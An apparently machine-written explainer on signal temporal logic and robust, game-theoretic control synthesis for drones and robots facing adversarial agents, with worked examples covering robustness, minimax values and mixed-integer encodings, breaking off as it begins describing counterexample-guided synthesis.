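# Robust policies for autonomous systems facing unknown adversarial agents under signal temporal logic

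## How does signal temporal logic state a task when other agents are present?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on real-valued quantities that change over time, such as an aircraft's position. An engineer can use it to specify what a drone, car or robot must do, by when, and what it must avoid. A computer can then check a recorded flight against the specification or search for a policy that satisfies it. A policy is a rule that chooses each action from what the system has observed so far. Finding such a policy is much harder when other agents share the space, because the designer does not control them or know how they will behave, and some may be hostile.

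A delivery drone might have to reach a customer's landing pad within 300 seconds, with a no-fly zone near the direct route and another company's drone in the air whose destination is undisclosed. *STLGame* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar situation, in which drones have delivery deadlines and hourly warehouse visits in airspace shared by competing companies. The delivery drone is the ego agent, the system whose policy the designer writes. The other drone is the opponent. This term covers any agent outside the designer's control, because the designer cautiously assumes that such an agent may work against the task.

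### The joint system and the formula

One equation describes both drones together:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Raman, Donzé and colleagues used this model in *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2015). The state x holds the positions and velocities of both drones, u is the ego agent's command at step t, and w is the opponent's. The starting state and the two sequences of commands determine the trajectory. The designer knows f and the set of commands open to the opponent, which is limited by its engine, but not which command the opponent will pick. In the same kind of model, w can also stand for a gust of wind. Yin, Gao and Yu point out in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) that a single non-deterministic model covers imperfect actuators, people walking freely around a robot, and terrain whose properties the robot learns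 only on arrival.

An STL formula is built up from predicates. A predicate is an inequality μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ turns the current state into a number. Write p for the ego agent's position, q for the opponent's, c for the landing pad and z for the centre of the no-fly zone, all in metres. The delivery needs three predicates:

- 5 − dist(p, c) ≥ 0, the drone is within 5 metres of the pad;
- dist(p, z) − 50 ≥ 0, the drone is outside the no-fly zone;
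- dist(p, q) − 10 ≥ 0, the two drones are at least 10 metres apart.

STL has no special symbol for another agent. The separation predicate represents the opponent through q, which the ego agent does not control. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example of a robot that must keep a safe distance from a human. The truth of that statement depends on both of them, and it can become false while the robot stands still.

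Boolean operators (not, and, or) combine predicates, and temporal operators say when they must hold. The basic temporal operator is until: "φ until[a,b] ψ" requires ψ to become true at some step between a and b from now, with φ true up to then. "Eventually[a,b] φ" requires φ at some step in the interval, and "always[a,b] φ" requires it at every step. Both are shorthand, since "eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never occurs. With one step per second, the whole delivery task reads:

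eventually[0,300](dist(p, c) ≤ 5) and always[0,300](dist(p, z) ≥ 50) and always[0,300](dist(p, q) ≥ 10)

Temporal operators can be nested, in which case the inner operator's interval is measured from the time set by the outer one. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes along a mission of 10 minutes" as always[0,7](eventually[0,3] A and eventually[0,3] B). At every time from minute 0 to minute 7, the system must visit both regions within the next three minutes.

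The horizon of a formula is the trajectory length needed to decide, in every case, whether the formula holds. A predicate has horizon 0. Each temporal operator adds the upper end of its interval to the horizon of the formula it contains, while "and" and "or" take the longer horizon of their two sides. The patrol formula therefore has horizon 7 + 3 = 10. The formula eventually[1,10] always[2,5] φ has a horizon of 15 steps, because the inner formula may need to be evaluated from as late as step 10, and its interval ends 5 steps after that. For the purposes of the task, the horizon also determines how long the encounter with the opponent lasts.

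A designer can write an assumption about the opponent into the formula. Raman and colleagues use implications of the form "if the environment's inputs satisfy φe, then the system satisfies φs". In the delivery case, φe might be the assumption that the other drone never accelerates at more than 3 metres per second squared. But an implication with a false premise is true, so if the opponent breaks the assumption, the formula is satisfied even if the drones collide.

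### A number for the margin

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish passing another agent at 10.1 metres from passing it at 80 metres. STL therefore also assigns every trajectory a number ρ, called its STL robustness. This is the margin by which the trajectory satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). The definition follows the structure of the formula and gives the truth conditions alongside ρ.

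| Formula | True at step t when | ρ at step t |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the ρ of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of the two ρ |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of the two ρ |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some step from t+a to t+b | the largest ρ of φ over those steps |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every step from t+a to t+b | the smallest ρ of φ over those steps |
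| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some step t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ at every step from t to t′ | the largest value, over all such t′, of min(ρ of ψ at t′, smallest ρ of φ from t to t′) |

The sign of ρ shows whether the formula holds because minimum and maximum act on signs as "and" and "or" act on truth values. The smallest of several numbers is positive only if all of them are, and the largest is positive if any of them is. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) shows this by coding true as +1 and false as −1. The ordinary semantics of the logic then consists of minima, maxima and minus signs, and the same rules give ρ if the predicates keep their numerical values.

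Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved that ρ > 0 implies satisfaction and ρ < 0 implies violation, and noted that ρ = 0 implies neither. For instance, at x = 3, "x ≥ 3" is true and "not (x ≥ 3)" is false, yet both have ρ = 0. Yang and colleagues state the rule as "satisfied if and only if ρ ≥ 0", so their version is slightly too strong. This makes little difference to a designer who wants ρ to be above zero by some margin.

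A case small enough to do by hand has both agents moving along a line. The ego agent must reach position 3 within four steps and keep a distance of at least 1 from the opponent throughout:

eventually[0,4](x ≥ 3) and always[0,4](distance ≥ 1)

The autonomous system follows a fixed plan through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The opponent starts at position 6 and approaches, and from step 3 onwards it either retreats or keeps approaching.

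| Step | Ego agent | Opponent backs off | Distance | Opponent presses on | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The "eventually" part does not depend on the opponent. The values of x − 3 are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the largest is 1. The value of the "always" part is the smallest distance minus 1. When the opponent backs off, this is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so ρ = min(1, 0.5) = 0.5 and the task succeeds. When the opponent presses on, it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so ρ = min(1, −0.5) = −0.5 and the task fails. The ego agent acts the same way in both cases, so the difference in outcome is due entirely to the opponent's choice.

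The ego agent cannot tell the two cases apart until step 3, when it can see the opponent at 4.5 instead of 5. If it had then advanced to 3.25 instead of 4, it would have finished with ρ = 0.25 against that same opponent path. An open-loop plan, a sequence of actions fixed in advance, cannot make this correction. Yin and colleagues state more generally that an open-loop plan is enough for a deterministic system, but an uncontrolled environment calls for feedback.

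The size of ρ also measures how robust the verdict is. Donzé and Maler show that the verdict cannot flip if every predicate function changes by less than the absolute value of ρ at every step. With ρ = 0.5, the ego agent's plan also works against any opponent path that stays less than 0.5 away from the backing-off one at each step. The path of the opponent that presses on is a full unit away by step 4, so this guarantee does not cover it. The value of ρ is conservative, since the true margin may be larger. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that sits at 0 and must always lie in the interval from −1 to 2 or in the interval from −2 to 1. The signal could drift by almost 2 in either direction and still meet the requirement, but the rules return 1 because they evaluate each interval separately.

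The robustness value measures margin in space, not in time, so a drone that enters the landing area just before the deadline can score the same as one that has hovered there for minutes. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness to distinguish these cases. The value can also miss violations in a discrete-time model, where "always" means "at every sample", because two drones can pass too close between samples. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a verdict on the samples also holds in continuous time. The main condition is that the signal must not move further between samples than the computed margin.

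### Why the policy needs memory

For STL tasks, unlike many control problems, the current state generally does not give the controller all the information it needs. Aksaray and colleagues explain why. If the task is to visit A before B, the right move depends on whether the drone has already visited A, which its position does not show. The right move also depends on how much time is left. An agent at x = 2 that must exceed 3 at some point before the deadline has to head straight there if one step remains, but can take a detour if the mission has only begun. With nested operators, such as "eventually reach the region and then stay for τ steps", the agent also has to know how long it has already stayed.

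The most general approach is to let the action depend on the whole past. In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), the controller is a recurrent network whose hidden state summarizes all earlier inputs. Yang and colleagues also define policies over the history of observations and represent them with recurrent networks.

Short formulas can require very little memory. In the example on the line, tracking ρ requires only the current positions, a clock and two running numbers, which are the largest value of x − 3 so far and the smallest value of distance − 1 so far. Aksaray and colleagues instead store raw history by replacing the state with the last τ states. On a map of 100 cells, a history of five steps allows up to 10 billion combinations. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of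 Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, call this growth exponential and intractable for most real applications, and propose a more compact record of the past.

Opinion has shifted recently on how compact the memory can be for full STL. Linear temporal logic, which is older and has no real-time deadlines, translates into finite automata, and the automaton's current state serves as the memory. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) treats this as an advantage that full STL lacks. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) first chooses concrete times for the subgoals ("reach A at step 35, B at step 120"), so that a time index, a progress counter and a few flags are enough memory, but it leaves out "or" and requirements of the form "always eventually". *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) goes further and translates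 STL formulas into automata with a clock, so the memory is a list of automaton locations with clock readings. Its aim is a high probability of satisfaction, and it uses ρ only to evaluate the result. Both methods train an agent without an opponent.

Some tasks don't require a controller with memory. In the experiments in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), controllers with and without memory both satisfied the STL formulas, but those with memory avoided unnecessary detours on the way back.

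### From monitoring to games

STL began as a tool for checking signals rather than controlling systems. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Metric temporal logic added time intervals, and in 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković added predicates over real numbers and named the result signal temporal logic. The typical user had a simulated circuit and wanted to check whether its output met a requirement. In a later paper on monitoring, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. STL's added expressiveness makes it harder to construct a controller automatically from a formula. Tumova and colleagues note that this problem, called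 synthesis, is generally decidable for linear temporal logic but generally undecidable for STL. Work on opponents mostly uses bounded formulas and discrete steps, where a trajectory is a finite list of numbers.

Fainekos and Pappas defined the margin for metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler extended it to STL a year later. This gave control engineers a number to maximise, so they could turn a formula into an optimisation problem. The first methods to do so without dividing the state space into cells assumed a predictable environment. In 2015 Raman and colleagues dropped that assumption and tested their method on building climate control and on driving among adversarial agents. *Robust Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis* (Farahani, Raman and Murray, 2015) also addresses control under uncertain or adversarial conditions, and *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive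 Control* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2015) presents controllers for linear systems that withstand every disturbance within a known bound. In 2018 Muniraj and colleagues introduced a learning method for discrete actions. Yang and colleagues, who regard that work as the closest to their own, extended the idea to continuous steering and thrust.

Their STLGame treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the ego agent receives ρ at the end of the horizon and the opponent receives −ρ. The ego agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff, the minimax value. This value depends on who moves first and on what each side can observe. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) arrange these cases into a hierarchy of control problems in *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

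## What does it mean to guarantee a task against an unknown opponent?

A worst-case guarantee covers a set of possible opponents, and its strength depends on what each side knows when it acts. A game with two gates is small enough to show this exactly. The ego agent must fly through one of the gates to reach its landing pad, and the opponent can cover one of them. Each side chooses once and cannot change its mind. The left gate is wider, so it leaves a larger margin when it is open. The STL robustness ρ of each outcome is:

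| | Opponent covers left | Opponent covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent takes left | −1 | +2 |
| Ego agent takes right | +1 | −1 |

The ego agent completes its task whenever it and its opponent choose different gates. The best result it can guarantee is −1, +1 or an average of 0.2, depending only on who can see whose choice.

### What the designer does not know

In the two-gate game, the designer knows the table but not which gate the opponent will cover. Most work on STL with opponents likewise assumes that the dynamics and available commands are known and only the opponent's policy is unknown. A method that Yu and colleagues published in 2023 also assumes that the opponent keeps to one fixed policy and that the designer has data on its past behaviour, but Yang and colleagues assume neither.

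Unknown dynamics are a more serious problem. If the opponent might be large enough to cover both gates, the table is wrong, and so is any guarantee computed from it. Suppose a designer assumes the other drone accelerates at no more than 3 metres per second squared. From rest, it can then travel at most 24 metres in four seconds. If it can actually accelerate at 5, it can travel 40 metres, and the guarantee does not cover the extra 16. Aksaray and colleagues handle unknown dynamics by letting the agent learn from trial and error, but the uncertainty in their problem is random, not the work of an opponent choosing the worst outcome for the agent.

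A worst-case guarantee also doesn't require the designer to know the opponent's goals, because the opponent can act only through its available commands, whatever its goals are. Information about those goals can still improve the result. If the ego agent knew that the opponent had to pass through the left gate for a delivery of its own, it could go right and secure +1. In *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the worst-case approach overly conservative when other agents have objectives not entirely opposed to the ego agent's.

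Some methods estimate the opponent's goal during the encounter. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) gives each agent a fixed list of possible intents. The ego agent infers the true intent from observations, and its plan must satisfy a separate copy of every constraint for each listed intent. In *Aerial GRIPPER* (2026), a pursuing drone infers its target's objective but treats the target's dynamics as known. If both were unknown, the observed path would be ambiguous, since a drone that turns slowly may have a weak engine or no reason to turn faster. The paper leaves inferring both together to future work.

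### Who sees what, and when

The ego agent can fix an open-loop plan before the encounter. For the plan to be safe, there must be one command sequence u that satisfies the formula for every opponent sequence w. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call such a plan dominant. (Game theorists usually use this word for a choice that is at least as good as every alternative, even if it loses.) The two-gate game has no dominant plan, because each row of the table contains a −1. The best worst case is

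max over u of min over w of ρ = −1.

If the ego agent sees the opponent's choice first, it takes the open gate. The opponent can then do no better than cover the left one, which leaves the ego agent with the smaller margin:

min over w of max over u of ρ = +1.

In any game, the first quantity is at most the second. Here they differ by 2, which is how much the ego agent gains by choosing after its opponent rather than before.

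The value −1 applies even if the opponent cannot see the ego agent's choice, because "for every w" includes the command that happens to be the worst one for the chosen u. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about disturbances such as wind. A gust does not react to the controller, but one of the possible gusts is the worst for what the controller is doing.

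When the task lasts for several steps, there are many cases between these two extremes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write each case as an order of choices, using ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". With two steps there are six orders that keep each side's own moves in sequence, including these four:

| Order of choices | What the ego agent knows | Can a real controller do this? |
|---|---|---|
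| ∃u₀ ∃u₁ ∀w₀ ∀w₁ | nothing about the opponent's moves | yes, as an open-loop plan |
| ∃u₀ ∀w₀ ∃u₁ ∀w₁ | the opponent's first move, before its own second | yes, as a fully reactive policy |
| ∃u₀ ∀w₀ ∀w₁ ∃u₁ | both opponent moves, before its own second | no |
| ∀w₀ ∀w₁ ∃u₀ ∃u₁ | both opponent moves, before it starts | no |

The ego agent knows more in each row than in the row above, so if it can guarantee a task in one row, it can also guarantee that task in every row below. A real controller must choose u at each step before it sees w for that step. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call games that meet this condition "causal".

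A restricted form of rock, paper, scissors illustrates the benefit of reacting. The ego agent must get through two rounds without losing either. The opponent must open with rock or scissors. After rock it may play only rock or scissors, and after scissors only scissors or paper. Rock is a safe opening for the ego agent, but no second move fixed in advance is safe, because the opponent's second move could be any of the three. The ego agent can instead copy the opponent's first move in the second round. This is safe because the opponent cannot play paper after rock, or rock after scissors.

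Games that give the ego agent foresight are useful for computation, even though no real controller can play them. If a first move fails even when the agent then sees the opponent's entire future, the designer can discard that move. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start with this kind of game and gradually replace foresight with what the agent will actually have observed. For a horizon of H steps, their procedure changes the game at most 2H times before it either finds a causal policy or stops without one. Each game can take a lot of computation to solve, and they use a counterexample-guided search to do it.

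A common shortcut is to compute a dominant plan, carry out its first action, observe the opponent, and compute a new plan. This makes the controller reactive without solving a game with alternating moves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that this shortcut is not always feasible. In their example, no two-round plan is dominant at the start, so the controller has no first action to carry out, even though a winning reactive policy exists.

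### Reaction in continuous time

Players in continuous time don't alternate moves, so Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the worst-case result of a game for every state and time, uses non-anticipative strategies. Such a strategy γ maps the ego agent's whole control signal to a signal for the opponent. If two ego control signals are the same up to time s, the opponent's responses to them must also be the same up to time s. The opponent can therefore react to the ego agent's current command but not to its future ones. Bansal and colleagues call this an "instantaneous informational advantage". *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the same convention and describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative.

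The value of the game is

V = inf over γ of sup over u of ρ(u, γ[u]),

where inf and sup are the counterparts of minimum and maximum for infinite sets. The formula may seem to put the opponent at a disadvantage, because it commits to γ before the ego agent picks u. The two-gate game shows why it does not. There, γ is a rule that assigns a gate for the opponent to each choice by the ego agent, and only four such rules exist:

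| Opponent's rule | Ego agent's best choice | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| always cover left | right | +1 |
| always cover right | left | +2 |
| cover the gate the ego agent takes | either | −1 |
| cover the other gate | left | +2 |

The opponent picks the rule that matches the ego agent's choice, and the value is −1, the same as when the ego agent openly moves first.

The sign of V determines who can win. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) states this result for any continuous score that is positive when the task succeeds, and notes that temporal-logic robustness has the required sign. If V > 0, the ego agent has a successful control signal against each non-anticipative opponent strategy. If V < 0, the opponent has a single strategy that defeats every control signal. Because the successful signal may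 depend on the opponent's strategy, the ego agent also needs a rule for choosing its action during the encounter. Bansal and colleagues derive such a rule from the value function.

If V is exactly zero, the opponent wins only under conditions that earlier theorems left out. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give a counterexample in which a point moves along a line at speed a + b. The ego agent can choose any a from −1 to 1, but the opponent's b must be exactly −1 or +1. The point starts at 0, and the opponent wins if the point is there at the final moment. If the ego agent chooses a = 0, the opponent can keep the point as close to 0 as it likes by switching quickly, so the value is zero. The opponent still loses, because its switching must at some moment push the point slightly off 0, and the ego agent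 can then push at full speed in the same direction. The opponent can cancel that push but not reverse it. If b could take every value between −1 and 1, the opponent could hold the point at 0 and win. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry much about such cases, and a designer who requires V to exceed a positive margin avoids them.

### Choosing at random

If neither side sees the other's choice, the ego agent can do better than −1 by choosing at random. A policy of this kind is called mixed. Let p be the probability that the ego agent takes the left gate. Its average ρ is then

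- 1 − 2p if the opponent covers left;
- 3p − 1 if the opponent covers right.

As p rises, the first average falls and the second grows. The smaller of the two is therefore largest when they are equal, at p = 2/5, where both are 0.2. The opponent can keep the ego agent's average from exceeding 0.2 by covering the left gate with probability 3/5. Knowing that p = 2/5 does not help the opponent. But if it sees which gate the ego agent has drawn before choosing which one to cover, the value drops back to −1.

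The number 0.2 is the minimax value of the blind game. The two policies also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. If one ego policy secures at least v against every opponent, and one opponent policy holds every ego policy to at most v, then the result when they meet is exactly v and neither side can improve on it alone. Conversely, at any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each side's policy secures the equilibrium result against any policy the other side could use. Yang and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they search for a Nash equilibrium to obtain a worst-case policy.

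The equivalence holds only if the game has a value, meaning that the most the ego agent can guarantee itself equals the least the opponent can hold it to. Without randomisation, the two-gate game has no value and no equilibrium, because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching gates. Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a best response. If both sides choose a gate by tossing a fair coin, the average ρ is 0.25. The ego agent could raise it to 0.5 by always going left, and the opponent could lower it to 0 by always covering left. The exploitability is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

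John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value in mixed policies. Steering and thrust vary continuously, so each side has infinitely many choices and a value may not exist. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a value in mixed policies does exist if both sets of choices are compact (for lists of numbers, bounded and including their limits) and the payoff is continuous. Open-loop plans with bounded commands and payoff ρ meet these conditions if the dynamics and the predicates are continuous, because minimum and maximum preserve continuity. Satisfaction jumps from 0 to 1 as ρ crosses zero, but the theorem also covers jumps of this simple kind. With more complicated jumps, a value may not exist. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a game on the numbers from 0 to 1 in which one player can guarantee an average of only 1/3, but the other cannot hold that player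 below 3/7.

Reactive policies are functions of the whole history, and the set of all such functions is usually not compact. If the designer restricts both sides to neural networks of a fixed size with bounded weights and continuous outputs, Glicksberg's theorem applies again, but the resulting value holds only against opponents that such a network can represent.

In continuous time, the usual requirement is the Isaacs condition, which Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, state as

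sup over u of inf over v of f(t, x, u, v)·p = inf over v of sup over u of f(t, x, u, v)·p

for every time t, state x and direction p, where v is the opponent's command. In other words, at each instant it must not matter which side reacts to the other when they push the state in opposite directions. The condition holds if each drone's command affects only its own motion, because f is then a sum of one term in u and one term in v, and each side can optimise its own term separately. For two such drones that observe each other continuously, the opponent's instantaneous advantage does not change the value.

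A continuous version of the two-gate game violates the condition. Suppose both sides choose a gate at every instant, and a score grows at the rate shown in the table. After one second, the score is −1 if the opponent can react instantly and +1 if the ego agent can. Buckdahn and colleagues prove that randomisation restores a value in games like this. They divide time into short intervals, and in each interval, each side randomises without seeing the other's current draw. As the intervals shrink, the upper and lower values converge to the same limit, which is 0.2 in this example.

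### Margin, probability or certainty

A policy can guarantee an average ρ of 0.2 and still fail in most runs, even though a positive ρ in any single run means that the task succeeds. If the ego agent takes the left gate with probability 2/5 and the opponent always covers the right one, the two meet in 60% of runs. The average is still 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, because the large margin on the left outweighs the more frequent failures on the right.

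| Probability of taking left | Violations if opponent covers left | Violations if opponent covers right | Worst-case average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 40% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | −1 |

A designer who wants as few violations as possible would choose p = 1/2, which caps them at 50% but lowers the guaranteed average to 0. The violation rate at equilibrium isn't guaranteed either. When both agents follow their equilibrium policies, the ego agent fails in 48% of runs, but the opponent can raise this to 60% by always covering the right gate, without doing any worse in terms of ρ.

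"Guaranteeing the task" can mean three things. Sure satisfaction means that ρ is positive in every run, whatever the opponent does. A designer can instead maximise the worst-case probability of satisfaction, or the worst-case expected value of ρ, which is the objective in STLGame. A positive expected value gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction, but often a weak one. If the expected value is at least v > 0 and ρ never exceeds M, the task succeeds with probability at least v/M. In the two-gate game this bound is 0.2/2, or 10%.

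However, expected ρ has an advantage in training. Aksaray and colleagues trained one policy to maximise the probability of satisfaction and another to maximise expected ρ, with no opponent present. The agent had to keep returning to two regions on a grid of 16 cells, and its moves did not always have the intended result. After 2,000 training episodes each, the policy trained on probability satisfied the formula in 73.2% of 500 test runs, and the policy trained on ρ in 93.6%. A policy that truly maximised the probability could not have done worse than the other, so the gap reflects how well each one learned. Training on ρ gives partial credit for near misses, which guides the search, whereas the probability objective counts all failures the same. It therefore makes sense to train on ρ and then measure the worst-case violation rate separately.

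Randomisation cannot help with sure satisfaction, because every possible draw would have to succeed, but it can help with slightly weaker targets. Suppose the ego agent loses only time when it chooses a covered gate, and can try again. If it tosses a fair coin at each attempt, it will eventually get through with probability 1, although an opponent that guesses right every time could block it forever. *Concurrent Reachability Games*, which deals with simultaneous moves, calls this almost-sure winning. It also defines limit-sure winning, in which a player can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired, and presents sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning as a strict hierarchy. According to *A survey of stochastic omega regular games*, the three coincide when players take turns and transitions are deterministic. If a deadline allows only three attempts at the gates, the coin-tossing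 agent fails with probability 1/8 against any opponent, and no other policy has a better worst case.

A minimax policy guarantees the best result possible under the stated rules, but that result may still be unacceptable. In the single-attempt game, no policy can bring the worst-case violation rate below 50%, which is far too high for a drone that flies near people. If the opponent can cover both gates, every run fails whatever the policy, so every policy is minimax. When the best result is unacceptable, the remedy is to change the game. A sensor that shows the ego agent which gate the opponent has covered before it chooses raises the value from an average of 0.2 to a guaranteed +1.

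## Can optimisation find a plan that no opponent can break?

An optimiser can find a plan that no opponent can break, or prove that none exists, when the task has a fixed horizon, time advances in steps, the dynamics and predicates are linear, and the opponent has finitely many commands. Without these conditions, the problem either requires a great deal of computation or is impossible for any algorithm to solve.

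### Which versions a computer can solve

Linear temporal logic is the easiest starting point, because it has no clock times and its games usually have finitely many positions. Even so, deciding who wins a zero-sum game with a goal in this logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, so for any algorithm the time needed in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A bound of 2^(2^n), for example, is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues (2020), in *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives*, show that some richer games, whose players care first about a temporal-logic goal and then about long-run costs, stay in the same class.

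Deadlines in continuous time make the problem undecidable, so no algorithm answers correctly for every formula. Patricia Bouyer, Laura Bozzelli and Fabrice Chevalier proved this in 2006 for metric temporal logic and systems modelled as finite machines with clocks. Their result holds even for finite sequences of events, where a computer can still check a given system against a formula. Metric interval temporal logic, a fragment of this logic, forbids single-point intervals, so it can express "between 9 and 10 seconds ago" but not "exactly 10 seconds ago". With this restriction, an algorithm can decide whether some behaviour satisfies a formula, but not whether a controller can enforce it. Laurent Doyen and colleagues proved that control remains undecidable for infinite sequences in 2009, and Thomas Brihaye and colleagues extended the result to finite ones in 2016. For finite sequences, control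 becomes decidable in both logics if the designer fixes how many clocks the controller has and how finely it can measure time.

The problem is difficult partly because a controller may need unlimited memory. To check what happened exactly 10 seconds ago, it must remember every change in the last 10 seconds, and in continuous time there is no limit to the number of changes. STL also adds continuous motion, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that even checking a finished controller is then undecidable for simple systems.

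A bounded horizon and sampled time remove both difficulties. With one step per second, the delivery task depends on 301 samples of the state. If the dynamics and predicates are linear, the question becomes a statement about finitely many real numbers, built from linear inequalities, "and", "or", "there is" and "for every". Algorithms exist that can decide whether any such statement is true.

The computation needed to find a plan depends on how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in the problem statement. If the opponent's path is known, only the ego agent's commands remain to be chosen, and checking a proposed plan is quick. If the plan must work against every opponent, each check requires a search through the opponent's options. When the two sides alternate at every step, the search must cover a tree of moves and replies. With three commands per side at each step, a 10-step encounter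 has 9^10 possible courses, about 3.5 billion, and a 50-step encounter has about 5 × 10^47. Most optimisation methods therefore look for an open-loop plan that works against every opponent sequence, and replan as the encounter unfolds.

### Writing the formula as linear constraints

Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, translated STL formulas into mixed-integer programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The translation needs linear predicates, and distance is not linear, so a designer can replace the circular landing pad with a square inside it. The separation rule becomes a choice between four inequalities: the ego agent must be at least 10 metres to the left of the opponent, to the right, above or below. This is slightly stricter than requiring a distance of 10 metres, so meeting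 it guarantees the original rule. A square around the no-fly zone works the same way.

The translation then has four steps.

1. For every time step k, add the dynamics x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Cw(k) as a constraint.
2. For every predicate μ(x) ≥ 0 and every time step, add a binary variable z, which is either 0 or 1, and the constraint −M(1 − z) ≤ μ(x(k)) ≤ Mz. M is a constant larger than any value that μ can take. If z = 1, the constraint forces μ to be at least 0. If z = 0, it forces μ to be at most 0.
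3. For every operator, add a variable y between 0 and 1. For "and" or "always" over z₁, ..., zₙ, require y ≤ zᵢ for each i, and y ≥ z₁ + ... + zₙ − (n − 1). For "or" or "eventually", require y ≥ zᵢ for each i, and y ≤ z₁ + ... + zₙ. "Until" is an "or" over the possible end times, with an "and" for each.
4. Require y = 1 for the whole formula.

Suppose the ego agent is 18 metres to the right of the opponent. The predicate "at least 10 metres to the right" then has the value 18 − 10 = 8. Setting z = 0 would require 8 ≤ 0, so z must be 1, and the "or" over the four directions is true.

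A task with 50 time steps already produces a large program:

| Part of the task | Predicates per step | Binary variables over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Be on the square pad at some step | 4 | 200 |
| Stay outside the square no-fly zone | 4 | 200 |
| Keep 10 metres from the opponent | 4 | 200 |

The 600 binary variables have 2^600 settings, or about 4 × 10^180. The operators add 154 more variables, but their values follow from the binary ones. A solver avoids trying every setting by first letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear program. It then fixes fractional variables to 0 or 1 one at a time and drops any branch whose linear program has no solution. A very large M makes this method less effective. With μ = 8 and M = 1,000,000, the relaxed constraint only requires z to be at least 0.000008, so the linear program gives almost no information about whether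 the predicate holds.

Vince Kurtz and Hai Lin published a more compact encoding in 2022. It needs no binary variables for "and", and about log₂ n binary variables for a choice between n options. In the example, six binary variables select the step at which the drone is on the pad, and each of the two avoidance rules uses two per step to select a side. This reduces the total number of binary variables from 600 to 206.

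To maximise the margin, rather than only encode a yes-or-no answer, the program needs a variable for ρ at every part of the formula. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) gives the constraints for a minimum. The variable p must be at most each of the values, and at least the one whose binary switch is on. In the earlier example on a line, where the opponent presses on, the two parts of the formula have values 1 and −0.5. Turning on the first switch would require p ≥ 1 and p ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so the second switch must be on and p = −0.5. Reversing the inequalities gives a maximum.

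According to Raman and colleagues, the number of binary variables grows in proportion to the horizon times the number of operators in the formula. Extra state variables add relatively little, while nested temporal operators add more because they lengthen the horizon.

### Propose a plan, then attack it

The encoding can find a plan against one opponent sequence, but a real opponent has many. Raman and colleagues handle this with counterexample-guided synthesis (CEGIS), a technique from automatic programming. Their loop works as follows:

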